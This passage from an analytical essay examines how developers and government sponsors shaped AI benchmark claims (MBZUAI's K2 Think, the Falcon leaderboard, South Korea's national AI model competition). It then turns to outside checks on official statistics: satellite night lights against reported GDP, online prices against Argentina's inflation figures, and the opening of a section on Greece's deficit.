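K2 Think came first because of this weighting. On the three smaller tests together, it averaged 73.7 correct answers out of 90, compared with 76.8 for GPT-OSS 120B. On Omni-MATH-HARD, it averaged 105.1 out of 173, compared with 99.9 for GPT-OSS 120B. Overall, K2 Think was about two questions ahead, or 0.8 percentage points.

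Practising on the 87 problems could explain that entire lead if it raised K2 Think's accuracy on them by 2.4 percentage points, or about two questions. Explaining its lead over DeepSeek V3.1 would take a rise of about 11 points. The size of the effect is unknown because the team published only one score for all 173 problems. Scoring the 87 seen and 86 unseen problems separately, for K2 Think and its rivals, would give a good estimate.

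Other reasonable ways of averaging the same scores produce a different winner:

| Model | Every question counts equally (as published) | Each of the four tests counts equally | Omni-MATH-HARD left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 68.0 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 | 79.0 |

K2 Think leads only in the first column. Counting every question equally, as the team did, is common and not suspicious in itself. A test with 173 questions is also less noisy than one with 30, which is presumably why the team called Omni-MATH-HARD "perhaps the most compelling one". But the method is misleading here because Omni-MATH-HARD is contaminated and accounts for two thirds of the result.

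### Three attempts and an unnamed helper

The scores in the table above are for a system with several parts. A separate language model first writes a short plan. K2 Think then writes three answers, and a language model compares them and chooses one to submit. The team counted this whole procedure as a single attempt in each of its 16 runs, while each rival received the question once and gave one answer.

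K2 Think's method differs from publishing the best of ten runs because the model that compares its three answers has no access to the official solution, so a user could benefit from the same method in daily use. But almost any model improves when a judge model picks from three of its attempts. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of being correct, and the judge always picked a correct answer when there was one, the score would rise from 70% to 97%. K2 Think gained only 3.5 to 7.3 points on the four mathematics tests, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions and judges make mistakes.

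The critics also objected that the team did not identify the helper model. Without that information, nobody outside the team could repeat the test exactly. MBZUAI's claim counts only K2 Think's 32 billion weights, so if the helper is much larger, the complete system could be several times the advertised size. The team also reported that planning made responses up to 12% shorter, but it measured only the final response. That seems to leave out the two discarded attempts, which a user would also have to pay for.

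The team did publish scores for the trained model on its own, so readers can make the fairer comparison from the same paper:

| Test | K2 Think alone | K2 Think with helper and three attempts | Nemotron 32B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.3 | 90.8 | 87.1 | 70.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 23.5 |
| Omni-MATH-HARD | 56.7 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 23.9 |
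| All 263 questions | 63.6 | 68.0 | 65.8 | 33.1 |

Nvidia released Nemotron 32B in July 2025. It has the same number of weights as K2 Think and also started from Qwen 2.5, which makes it the closest available match. Without outside help, K2 Think scored lower than Nemotron on all four tests. The gaps on the 2024 AIME and HMMT are under one point and could be due to chance, but the gap on the 2025 AIME is five points.

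On all 263 questions, K2 Think alone scores 63.6, which is also below GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. This is the strongest evidence against the launch claim because it uses the team's own figures and averaging method, and keeps the contaminated test, which if anything favours K2 Think. The claim to outperform a model 20 times larger depended on giving K2 Think help that the larger model did not get.

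K2 Think alone scored far higher than Qwen3 30B, a newer Alibaba model of similar size, but the scores for Qwen3 30B look unreliable. It scored 71% on one school competition and 24% on another, while QwQ-32B, an older Alibaba model, scored 79% and 51%. A poor choice of settings or version is a more likely explanation than a real difference in ability that large.

### Weaker settings and old versions

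GPT-OSS models let the user choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. According to the ETH researchers, the K2 Think team ran them at medium effort, although high is the usual choice for difficult benchmarks. The team's results table specifies high effort for two closed OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, but gives no effort level for GPT-OSS.

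The team gave every model the same temperature and a limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). Equal settings can still hurt a model that writes longer answers. Qwen3 235B, Alibaba's larger model, used an average of 45,701 tokens per Omni-MATH-HARD problem, against 30,050 for K2 Think. Because its average was so close to the limit, Qwen3 probably ran out of space on some of the hardest problems. The team chose the limit and did not report in the paper how many answers it cut off.

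The critics also found that the team had used outdated versions of some rivals. The team acknowledged one case in its paper. It tested the original DeepSeek R1 and left out the updated version, explaining that the update performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1. This had little effect on the overall comparison, since V3.1 was included, but it added an easy rival to the list of models K2 Think had beaten.

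The ETH researchers then ran K2 Think without its helper on MathArena's competitions. They judged it competent but well short of GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and found it was not even competitive with GPT-OSS 20B. In its own team's paper, K2 Think had beaten GPT-OSS 20B on all four mathematics tests, by between 4 and 19 points.

K2 Think's published combined score was 4.4 points higher than its combined score alone, so the overstatement was at least that large. Contamination and the rivals' weaker settings add an unknown amount. The change in rank matters more than the size of the gap, because officials had announced a rank. K2 Think was a good small model, roughly level with Nvidia's, but the president's website had called it the most advanced open-source reasoning model in the world.

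### What MBZUAI changed in the next version

Before the critique, Xing had told The National that "even criticisms and stress tests" would help improve the model. The version of the technical paper dated 15 September 2025 keeps the combined average and the main claim. Its main text does not mention the critique, although that date may have been too early for a response. In its later announcements, MBZUAI does not answer the ETH researchers by name. Whether the team replied elsewhere is unconfirmed.

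MBZUAI addressed the contamination and the three attempts in its next model, K2 Think V2, released on 27 January 2026. The model has 70 billion weights and starts from the university's own base model instead of Alibaba's. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the team removed test questions from the training data. The team published that data again so that others could check. On the model's download page, IFM, the MBZUAI institute that built it, reports the average of 16 runs with one attempt per question. V2 scored 90.4 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 77.7 for the original model alone. But V2 has more than twice as many weights, so its score does not test the claim that a 32-billion-weight model can match the largest ones.

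MBZUAI also cited an outside evaluation by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. By the university's account, V2 scored four points higher than its base model on the company's overall index, and its score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. Its hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%, which means that when V2 failed to answer a question correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of admitting that it did not know. MBZUAI concluded that V2 was the strongest fully open-source reasoning model, a category that includes only models whose developers publish their training data and code as well as their weights. This is a much narrower claim than the one officials made in September, because the category excludes GPT-OSS and DeepSeek.

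Three benchmarks allow a rough check of MBZUAI's scores against the outside results reproduced in LLMBase's *mbzuai Models*. On the science test GPQA Diamond, MBZUAI reported 73.0% and Artificial Analysis 71.3%, a difference of about three questions out of 198. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the two sources give the same scores, 33.0% and 9.5%. MBZUAI could have copied the outside results, so the exact matches are weak evidence that its own testing is accurate. The outside results on LLMBase include no mathematics competitions, the subject of the 2025 dispute, so the public still had only the developer's own results for those.

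An outside score also needs a date, because the index behind it can change. LLMBase gives V2 an overall index score of 24.1, while Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* showed an estimated score of 11 in October 2026, against a median of 8 for open models of similar size. The two figures are not comparable because Artificial Analysis had revised its index in the meantime; the model itself had not become worse. A sponsor that still quoted 24.1 beside newer models' scores would be overstating the model's position.

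By then MBZUAI had moved on to K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion weights. In its September 2026 launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) claimed the best results in the industry for the three smallest models but did not name an outside evaluator. It again published the weights, code and training data, and one of its directors invited developers to "verify every claim we make".

### Falcon and the 2023 leaderboard

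Outside rankings can also be wrong, as happened with an earlier Emirati model. In May 2023, Abu Dhabi's state-run Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B, which went to the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Meta's larger LLaMA 65B. Other developers noticed that LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was far below the one Meta had published. Hugging Face found that three widely used programs for running MMLU scored the same answers differently. One compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A to D, while the leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. LLaMA trailed Falcon by 48.8% to 52.7% with the leaderboard's program, but led by 63.6% to 55.8% with the original one. Nobody showed that the institute had done anything improper. It had only publicised the result, and Hugging Face had taken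 the program, the LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face recalculated the scores with a corrected version, which put LLaMA back ahead of Falcon. It replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones in June 2024, partly because of contamination, and retired the leaderboard in March 2025.

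## South Korea's national model competition

In June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to produce a national AI model. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate competitors in stages until two were left. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the target was a language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones.

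Rio's city hall and MBZUAI each announced scores for their own models. The Korean ministry does not build models, but it funds the competitors, decides how to judge them and announces the results. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public agency, manages the judges, and another public agency, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), runs one of the tests.

The main prize is computing power. In a briefing reported in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026), a ministry official put the cost of renting processors for the three teams that survived the August 2026 round at about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won in total. The competitors therefore have their own strong reasons to seek higher scores.

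The 95% target is vague unless the ministry says what it will measure. On NIA's test in August, the weakest of the four remaining teams had 95% of the leader's score. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, the weakest team had about two thirds of the leader's score. A sponsor that can choose the measure late in the project has considerable control over whether it meets its target.

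### The January 2026 round

The first evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user ratings. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said in Kim's report that the benchmark part combined tests common to all the teams with tests proposed by each team. Teams that can propose tests will choose ones that suit their models. The ministry dropped this arrangement for August and used the Artificial Analysis index instead.

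The argument in January was mostly about where the models came from, as it later was in Rio. The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had built from scratch. The head of a smaller AI company accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage opened its training records to outsiders, and the accuser apologised. Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's largest search engine, had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its model's image-processing component. Naver Cloud argued that reusing a standard component was normal and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry ruled that Naver Cloud's model failed the independence requirement.

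The ministry's decision on Naver depended more on a definition than on a measurement. Both sides accepted that Naver's model contained a component from Alibaba, and the ministry had to decide whether the model still counted as Korean. Developers routinely reuse each other's components, so a stricter or looser reading of "from scratch" would have been defensible. The ministry's reading determined whether one of the country's largest AI developers stayed in the competition.

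The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to drop only one team. It then drew criticism for changing the original rules to hold a separate selection for an additional team, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 employees, won the place.

The choice of judges for that selection came up in parliament's annual audit in October. Five of the eight had judged earlier stages of the project, and three of those had sat on the January panel, according to Choi (2026), in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Across all of NIPA's programmes over five years, the busiest tenth of active judges did 38% of the evaluations, while 57% of registered judges did none. Judges who hope to be invited back have a reason not to embarrass the agency that invites them, though repeat service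 is not evidence of bias and few people in Korea have the necessary expertise.

LG AI Research came first in January and advertised its model, K-EXAONE, as seventh among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. That category excludes the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, reported that Motif's August score ranked fourth among open-weight models and tenth among all models. A developer or ministry can truthfully quote either rank, and will usually prefer the higher one.

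### The August 2026 round

Four teams entered the second evaluation: LG AI Research, the telephone company SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif. The ministry kept the 40–35–25 split and divided the 40 benchmark points into two parts. The Artificial Analysis index was worth 25 points. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, so the teams did not report their own scores. NIA's confidential test was worth 15 points and covered mathematics, general knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following.

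Ten outside experts scored each team's strategy, results, plans and contribution to the Korean AI industry. Two panels then tried the models. A panel of 49 professional users from AI start-ups could award up to 15 points, and a panel of 185 members of the public could award up to 10.

*과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026), a report on the full results, gives each team's marks in every category:

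| Team | Score on the index itself | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif led the index by ten points and came last overall, so the ministry eliminated it.

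### How a 16-point lead became four points

Motif scored 16 points more than LG on the index, but gained only about four points on LG in the ministry's marking. Motif complained that this hid a large difference in ability. In *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, an opinion article written before the ministry released the full marks, Park (2026) suspected that NIA's test had erased most of Motif's lead. The ministry had not published its conversion formula.

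The index runs to 100 and was worth 25 points, so the simplest formula would multiply the index score by 0.25. A score of 47 would then earn 11.75 points, but the ministry gave Motif 11.9. The difference comes from rounding. Yoo (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'*, gives Motif's index score as 47.4, and a quarter of that is 11.85, which rounds to 11.9.

The formula also fits the other teams. SK Telecom received 22.2 points for benchmarks, 13.4 of them from NIA's test, which leaves 8.8 for its index score. The formula gives 8.75, a quarter of 35. The ministry did not list the index marks of Upstage and LG separately, but the average for all four teams implies that the two earned 17.2 points together. The formula gives 17.0, and rounding in the two index scores can account for the difference.

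A quarter of 16 is four, so multiplying by 0.25 is enough to explain the change. Park's suspicion was wrong. LG's score on NIA's test works out at about 12.8 and Motif's was 12.7, so the test reduced Motif's lead by only about a tenth of a point.

The formula gives every index point equal weight and awards full marks only at 100. According to Kim's (2026) critical commentary, *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, even the best models in the world struggled to pass 50. In practice, a team could therefore earn only about half of the 25 points. The experts, by contrast, gave every team between 77% and 84% of the available marks.

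A category's effect on the ranking depends on the gap between the best and worst teams' scores rather than on its maximum points. The gap was about four points on the index and five on the user ratings, each worth 25 points. It was 2.4 on the expert evaluation, worth 35 points, and 0.7 on NIA's test, worth 15.

Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, defends the conversion in the column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (Lee, 2026). He argues that nobody knows exactly what a gap of 16 points on the index means in practice, so a ministry should not let it dominate. That is a good reason to limit the weight of the index, but it applies equally to the user ratings, which the ministry counted in full even though their gaps are at least as hard to interpret.

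### The same marks under other weights

The published marks are detailed enough to recalculate the totals under different rules:

| Rule | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Index worth all 40 benchmark points, NIA's test dropped | 62.4 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 60.2 | Motif |
| Benchmarks worth 50 points, the rest reduced in proportion | 68.1 | 67.7 | 66.1 | 65.1 | Motif |
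| Benchmarks worth 60 points, the rest reduced in proportion | 65.6 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 64.4 | LG |
| Full marks on the index set at 50 instead of 100 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 77.7 | LG |
| User ratings left out (total of 75) | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |

SK Telecom and Upstage survive under all six rules, so the choice of rule affects only whether LG or Motif is eliminated. Motif overtakes LG once benchmarks are worth about 55 points, and takes first place only when they are worth more than 68.

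Motif lost mainly because of its user ratings. It scored 4.0 points higher than LG on benchmarks but 2.4 lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with users, which left it 3.2 behind. Ryu said that the public panel had not affected the outcome, and Motif would indeed have finished last if the public's 10 points had been left out. It would also have finished last, by 0.3 points, if the ministry had left out only the professional users. If the ministry had left out both panels, Motif would have finished second. Ryu also said that no single category was decisive, but this is harder to accept because the user ratings as a whole changed which team was eliminated.

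These calculations show how much control a sponsor gains by setting the rules, but they do not prove that anyone inflated a score. An outside company ran the index tests, and its results for all four teams were public. Kim had listed the weights on 13 August, five days before the announcement, so the ministry did not invent them after seeing the totals. The teams would probably have prepared differently under other rules.

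### The ministry's reasons for its weights

The ministry wanted models that scored well and that Korean companies and public bodies would use. To that end, according to Seo (2026) in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"*, it raised the points experts could award for usability from 10 to 15 after the January round and gave users 25 points to award. The ministry says that it worked out the criteria with the teams over several meetings, and that none objected when it sent out the final version.

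Lee adds that the index tests models only on English text, so a country that wants a model for Korean offices needs other evidence. Lee also argues that if the index alone decided who received state support, every team would train for it, and the government would in effect be spending public money to climb a private company's leaderboard. This second argument applies Goodhart's law, and it is persuasive.

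Kim's commentary argues the opposite. A model's usability depends partly on the software around it, which a team of 30 can't polish as well as a telephone company can. Developers can improve that software later, but a weak model is much harder to fix. One expert told Kim that if usability were the main aim, the country could adopt an existing open-weight model.

The two sides disagree about what the project is for, and the ministry left room for both views. A target of 95% of the leading models' performance suggests a contest of ability, but 60 of the 100 points went to categories that depend heavily on human judgement. A government can choose to favour usefulness, but it should not then present the winner as the country's most capable model.

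The judgement categories are also the hardest to check. The ministry has not published the individual experts' marks or explained how it chose the experts. Lee, who defends the design, thinks that written assessments by ten people are too little to base 35 points on. He would replace impressions of usability with the share of set tasks a model completes, a measure others could reproduce.

Motif asked whether the users had known which company's model they were rating, since a familiar name could attract higher marks. The available accounts do not make this clear. Ryu said the ministry had checked the public panel for conflicts of interest and filtered out block votes and extreme ratings. Filtering is a sensible precaution, but it also lets the organiser change the result, so the organiser should publish the rule in advance and state how many ratings it removed.

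Park also reports that, as he understands it, the government allowed Motif only one consortium partner, the telephone company KT, and that this limit kept out Kakao, the owner of Korea's largest messaging service. This remains unconfirmed, but if true, the ministry limited Motif's access to users and then scored it on user ratings.

### Scores withheld, then released

On 18 August the ministry named the three surviving teams. For each of the three categories it gave only the average mark and the gap between first and last place. It did not say which team came first in any category or how far behind Motif finished.

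The ministry gave its explanation two days later. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports the ministry's view that naming the leading teams in January had brought them more recognition than their scores deserved and had risked stigmatising the others. The concern is fair, and in raising it the ministry also admitted how valuable a government ranking is to a company. In terms of the payoff rule, the ministry thought b, the reward for a higher score, was large enough to distort the market.

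Critics replied that the public had paid for the project. On 20 August the ministry published the top score on each of the five tests and the team that earned it. Motif had the best index result, SK Telecom led on NIA's test and with professional users, and LG led with the experts and the public. The ministry still withheld the total scores. On 27 August Motif filed a formal objection and asked for the full scores. The other teams agreed to publication, and the ministry released everything that evening.

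The ministry had a full set of marks on 18 August and chose to release the version that allowed the least checking. Outsiders could not have tested the 0.25 formula for all four teams or recalculated the ranking from an average and a gap. Withholding the marks also hurt the ministry's case, because the complete figures showed that the conversion was simple and that Motif lost by more than three points.

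Keeping the judges' names secret is easier to justify. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, according to an employee of a rival team, naming the judges would prevent them from serving again, and the pool was so small that the organisers had discussed using foreign professors. The ministry could avoid this problem by publishing each judge's marks without the name.

### The "benchmaxing" allegation

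Motif was also accused of "benchmaxing", which means shaping a model's training to raise its score on a particular benchmark. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, announced on LinkedIn that it had been the only data partner for Motif's model. Seo (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, reports claims in the industry that AfterQuery had approached several of the teams around a conference in July and told them that its data and methods could raise their scores on specific benchmarks.

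Rivals challenged Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration. According to Jang and colleagues, Motif replied that it had worked with AfterQuery to improve its model at multi-step tasks, not only to raise benchmark scores. Lee writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index, but that no one had established that it cheated.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. According to the ministry, the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (fitting a model so closely to particular examples that it does worse on new ones). The ministry accepted this finding and did not factor the matter into the scores.

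That answer is weaker than it sounds. A person in the industry pointed out to Seo that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's responses, not the data behind them. It might catch a model that recites answers, but it can't easily distinguish a model trained on thousands of very similar tasks from one that has improved in general. Artificial Analysis also had an interest in defending its own index.

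Motif's other results do not settle the question either. A model tuned to one benchmark should do well on it and poorly elsewhere, and Motif came last in everything except the index. But on NIA's test it was only 0.7 points behind the leader and nearly level with LG, which nobody accused of this. Its low user ratings could come from an unpolished product. The Chatbot Arena experiment by Singh and colleagues makes the suspicion reasonable, but a fair test would need new tasks in the areas the index covers. Motif promised to publish its weights and training code, which would let outsiders run such a test.

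The ministry publicised Motif's result on the day it eliminated the company. Ryu called Motif's technology world-class and cited the seven Korean companies among the 58 on the index as evidence that the country was becoming a major force in AI. If the index score was reliable, the ministry had eliminated the team with the most capable model, but if Motif had trained for the test, the ministry was advertising an overstated score. The ministry had little reason to look closely at the second possibility.

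### The objection and the plans for 2027

Motif at first accepted its elimination. Nine days later it filed an objection, in which it asked for an explanation of the experts' marks but said it did not want to overturn the result or join the next round. Under the ministry's procedure, the review focused on whether the process had been improper.

NIPA dismissed the objection on 10 September. Motif had submitted a six-page statement, but Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데* (2026) found that the reply gave only the result. Kim Dong-won's *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각* (2026) reports that the ministry promised to explain its reasoning to Motif separately, though whether it did so is unconfirmed. Since Motif had already given up its place, the ministry had little to lose by publishing its reasons.

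The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had meanwhile conceded that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards" (quoted in Nam). In response to reports in September that he might cancel the final round, he promised that it would go ahead. On 2 October the ministry confirmed the schedule. *독파모 끝까지 간다* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that the third stage will run until the end of January 2027, and that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in mid-February and continue supporting them as planned. The teams and the ministry were still negotiating the criteria, and Ryu said that once the criteria were final, he would ask each company to sign a statement that it had understood them.

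A signed statement would make it harder for a losing team to complain later that it had not understood the rules, but it would not help outsiders check the scores. The ministry also calls its criteria a "moving target" that has to follow changes in the technology. Updating the tests is sensible when models improve this fast, and it makes it harder for teams to train for them. But a sponsor that may revise the rules between rounds needs to set them publicly before each round, or nobody will be able to tell whether a change was made to keep up with the technology or to favour a team.

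The ministry is planning a separate project to build a model near the level of the world's best, with about 4.7 trillion won of government investment and a matching amount from private companies. Ryu told Ahn (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것*, that supplying 1,000 processors to each team was not enough to keep up. He said Korea could not realistically compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but could aim for roughly the level of the best Chinese models. This goal is more modest and believable than the earlier target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but it also needs a named test. In October Ryu was still consulting experts on how to define the new goal.

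## Growth, inflation and deficit figures checked from outside

Outsiders could recheck the Rio, K2 Think and Korean results because someone had published the weights, training data or marks they needed. Statistics offices rarely make this possible, because they collect returns from firms, shops and ministries in confidence and publish only totals. A reader who doubts a total has nothing to recalculate. Economists have sometimes got round this with an audit test, a second measure of the same thing that those being judged do not control. They have used satellite data to check economic growth and supermarket websites to check inflation. Greece's public deficit had no such test, and the correction had to come from the government's own accounts.

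### Night lights and reported growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Officials handle most of the data behind it, but satellites can record the light from cities, factories and roads at night, which usually gets brighter as a country produces more. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* points out that these images are harder to manipulate than accounting data.

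Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time light to check the growth that autocracies report. He measured how much a country's reported GDP rises when its light increases by 1% (the elasticity) and tested whether this depends on the political system. He classified governments by their yearly scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political and civil liberties. On the scale described in the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes*, a score below two means free, two to four partly free, and above four not free.

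Suppose true growth is e times the growth in light, and a government reports 1 + s times its true growth. Then

reported growth = (1 + s) × e × growth in light.

If true growth has the same relationship to growth in night-time light everywhere, autocracies that report more growth for the same increase in light must be overstating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that light grows by 10% and democracies accurately report 3% growth on average. If autocracies report 4.05% for the same increase in light, they overstate growth by 35%. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about that much.

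The exaggeration is 35% of the true growth rate, so true growth of 4% becomes reported growth of 5.4%. The error compounds over time. After twenty years, an economy growing at 4% is 2.2 times its original size, while one growing at 5.4% is nearly 2.9 times, so the reported economy would be 31% larger than the real one. The method detects only exaggerated growth, so it would miss a government that overstated its GDP by the same 20% every year.

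The gap remained when Martinez let e vary with economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of the statistics office. These factors could matter because light might track output differently in a country that depends on farming or oil, or has just connected its villages to the grid, and autocracies may have more such economies. Poor statistics alone would also be unlikely to explain the gap, since careless errors should sometimes make growth look too low.

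He also found that the gap grows when a government has more to gain from exaggerating, which is harder to explain by differences in lighting. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), examined years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Lenders such as the World Bank reserve their cheapest loans for poor countries, so a government close to the income limit has a reason not to look rich. That reason disappears once the country has lost the aid. In the payoff rule, b, the gain per point of exaggeration, is high in all three situations.

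An upcoming election does not change an economy's structure, so the election finding is good evidence. It is imperfect, because a government may also raise civil servants' pay before a vote, which increases GDP without adding any street lighting. In the draft, Martinez also split GDP into its components and found the gap only in those that rely on government information and get little outside verification. A country's exports, for example, appear as imports in its trading partners' records, so a ministry that invents exports risks contradiction. Pre-election pay rises could produce a gap in government spending, but they would not explain a gap that also appears after a country loses its aid.

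The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. The draft estimated that the most authoritarian regimes inflated growth rates by 15% to 30%, below the published 35%, so the result depends partly on how Martinez set up the calculation. His figure also measures only how much more autocracies overstate growth than democracies do, so if democracies exaggerate too, the true overstatement in autocracies is higher.

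The study also can't identify who altered a figure or prove that any particular country exaggerated, because the 35% is an average over many countries. An autocrat can therefore blame the others. Martinez also measured some of the exaggeration about 25 years after it happened, since his satellite series starts in 1992 and his first draft dates from December 2017. By then, the elections that the figures might have helped rulers win were long over.

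### Argentina's inflation and the supermarket websites

Elected governments also manipulate statistics, and Money and Banking gives Argentina's inflation as an example. Slides by the Argentine economist Alberto Cavallo, *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021), date the deception from 2007 to 2015. One chart compares official inflation with the rate households thought they were experiencing, as measured by Di Tella University in Buenos Aires. The chart shows the two rates separating in 2007, just after the government tried to identify the shops in the official sample and then intervened in the national statistics office, INDEC.

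The list of shops used to measure inflation needs to stay secret for the same reason that test questions do. An official who knows which shops the price collectors visit can press those shops to hold their prices down, and measured inflation will fall while prices elsewhere keep rising. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran Argentina's consumer price index, refused to hand over the list, and the government replaced her in early 2007. It kept control of INDEC, the national statistics agency, for the next eight years.

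Argentina's government stood to gain votes and money by understating inflation. It faced a presidential election in October 2007, which Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, the president's wife, won. It had also issued bonds whose value rose with the official price index, so a lower index reduced its payments to bondholders. Understating inflation also raised reported real growth, because economists calculate real growth by subtracting price rises from growth in money terms.

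Cavallo responded by collecting prices himself. A program visited supermarket websites every day and recorded each product's description, brand and price. According to his project's site, *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), he began publishing alternative indexes in 2007, using prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires and the methods INDEC had used before the intervention. Keeping INDEC's old methods was sensible, because the government could have blamed a new formula for the difference.

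*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used prices from the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. The online index came close to the official one in both its level and its main movements in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but not in Argentina. Cavallo's slides give Argentina's average annual inflation as 20.1% in the online index and 8.5% in the official one. The online rate was therefore about 2.4 times the official rate, a little less than the "nearly three times" in the study's summary.

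Over the 41 months of the study, inflation of 8.5% a year raises prices by about 32%, and inflation of 20.1% raises them by about 87%. A saver with 100 pesos in a bond linked to the official index would have had 132 pesos at the end, before interest, to buy goods that had risen from 100 pesos to 187. The bond would have lost 29% of its purchasing power, and the government would have kept the difference.

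An index based on a single supermarket leaves out rent, transport, doctors and most other services, and the store's online customers may be richer than average. If Cavallo had studied only Argentina, the government could have argued that the website was unrepresentative. The other four countries make that argument difficult, because the same method closely matched official inflation in each of them. The match in Venezuela is especially useful, since its government was politically close to Argentina's and its statistics office could easily have been suspected of the same thing. Argentina's government was also pressing supermarkets to limit their prices, which would, if anything, make a supermarket index understate inflation.

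### Fines for the private estimators and the IMF's censure

Argentines had reason to suspect the official inflation figure because consulting firms in Buenos Aires were publishing estimates far above INDEC's. In 2011 the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, fined several of these firms 500,000 pesos each, roughly $120,000 at the time, saying their figures misled the public. Opposition members of Congress then collected the firms' estimates and published the average each month under their own names, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines. For 2012 this "Congress index" showed inflation of about 25%, against an official 10.8%.

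Moreno could not do the same to Cavallo, because he had moved his work to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the United States and took his prices from public websites. The supermarkets could have blocked his program, but they needed to show their prices to customers. The firms were more exposed because they operated in the country whose government they were contradicting, much like a university laboratory that depends on the ministry whose model it tests.

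The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data, but it was slow to act against Argentina. It asked for corrections, set deadlines and extended them. On 1 February 2013, six years after the government took over the price index, the IMF censured Argentina for inaccurate inflation and GDP figures, the first time it had censured any member for this reason. A censure is a formal reprimand that can lead to the loss of access to IMF loans and eventually to expulsion. The threat was weak because Argentina had repaid its entire IMF debt in 2006 and was not asking for new loans.

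The government introduced a new index in 2014, but doubts about it continued. The problem was not fixed until after the opposition won the election of late 2015. The new government suspended the official figures and put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, an economist whose consulting firm had been fined by Moreno. The office resumed publishing an inflation rate in mid-2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

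Argentina's false inflation rate was exposed in less than a year but took nine years to correct. By 2008 anyone who followed the Argentine economy knew that the official rate was wrong, but the government carried on because neither the consultants nor Cavallo nor the IMF could impose serious consequences. Publicity had a more gradual effect, as lenders and journalists stopped relying on INDEC's figures. In 2012 The Economist replaced them with those of PriceStats, the company that grew out of Cavallo's project. This loss of trust reduced the benefit of publishing a false rate, at least abroad, though bondholders' payments were still calculated from the official one.

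### Greece's deficit

A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending exceeds its income in a year. Members of the European Union (EU) are supposed to keep it below 3% of GDP, and twice a year each national statistics office reports its figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Outsiders can't work out a deficit from satellite images or websites, because the information is in the books of ministries, hospitals and social security funds. Eurostat therefore depended on what the national offices chose to send.

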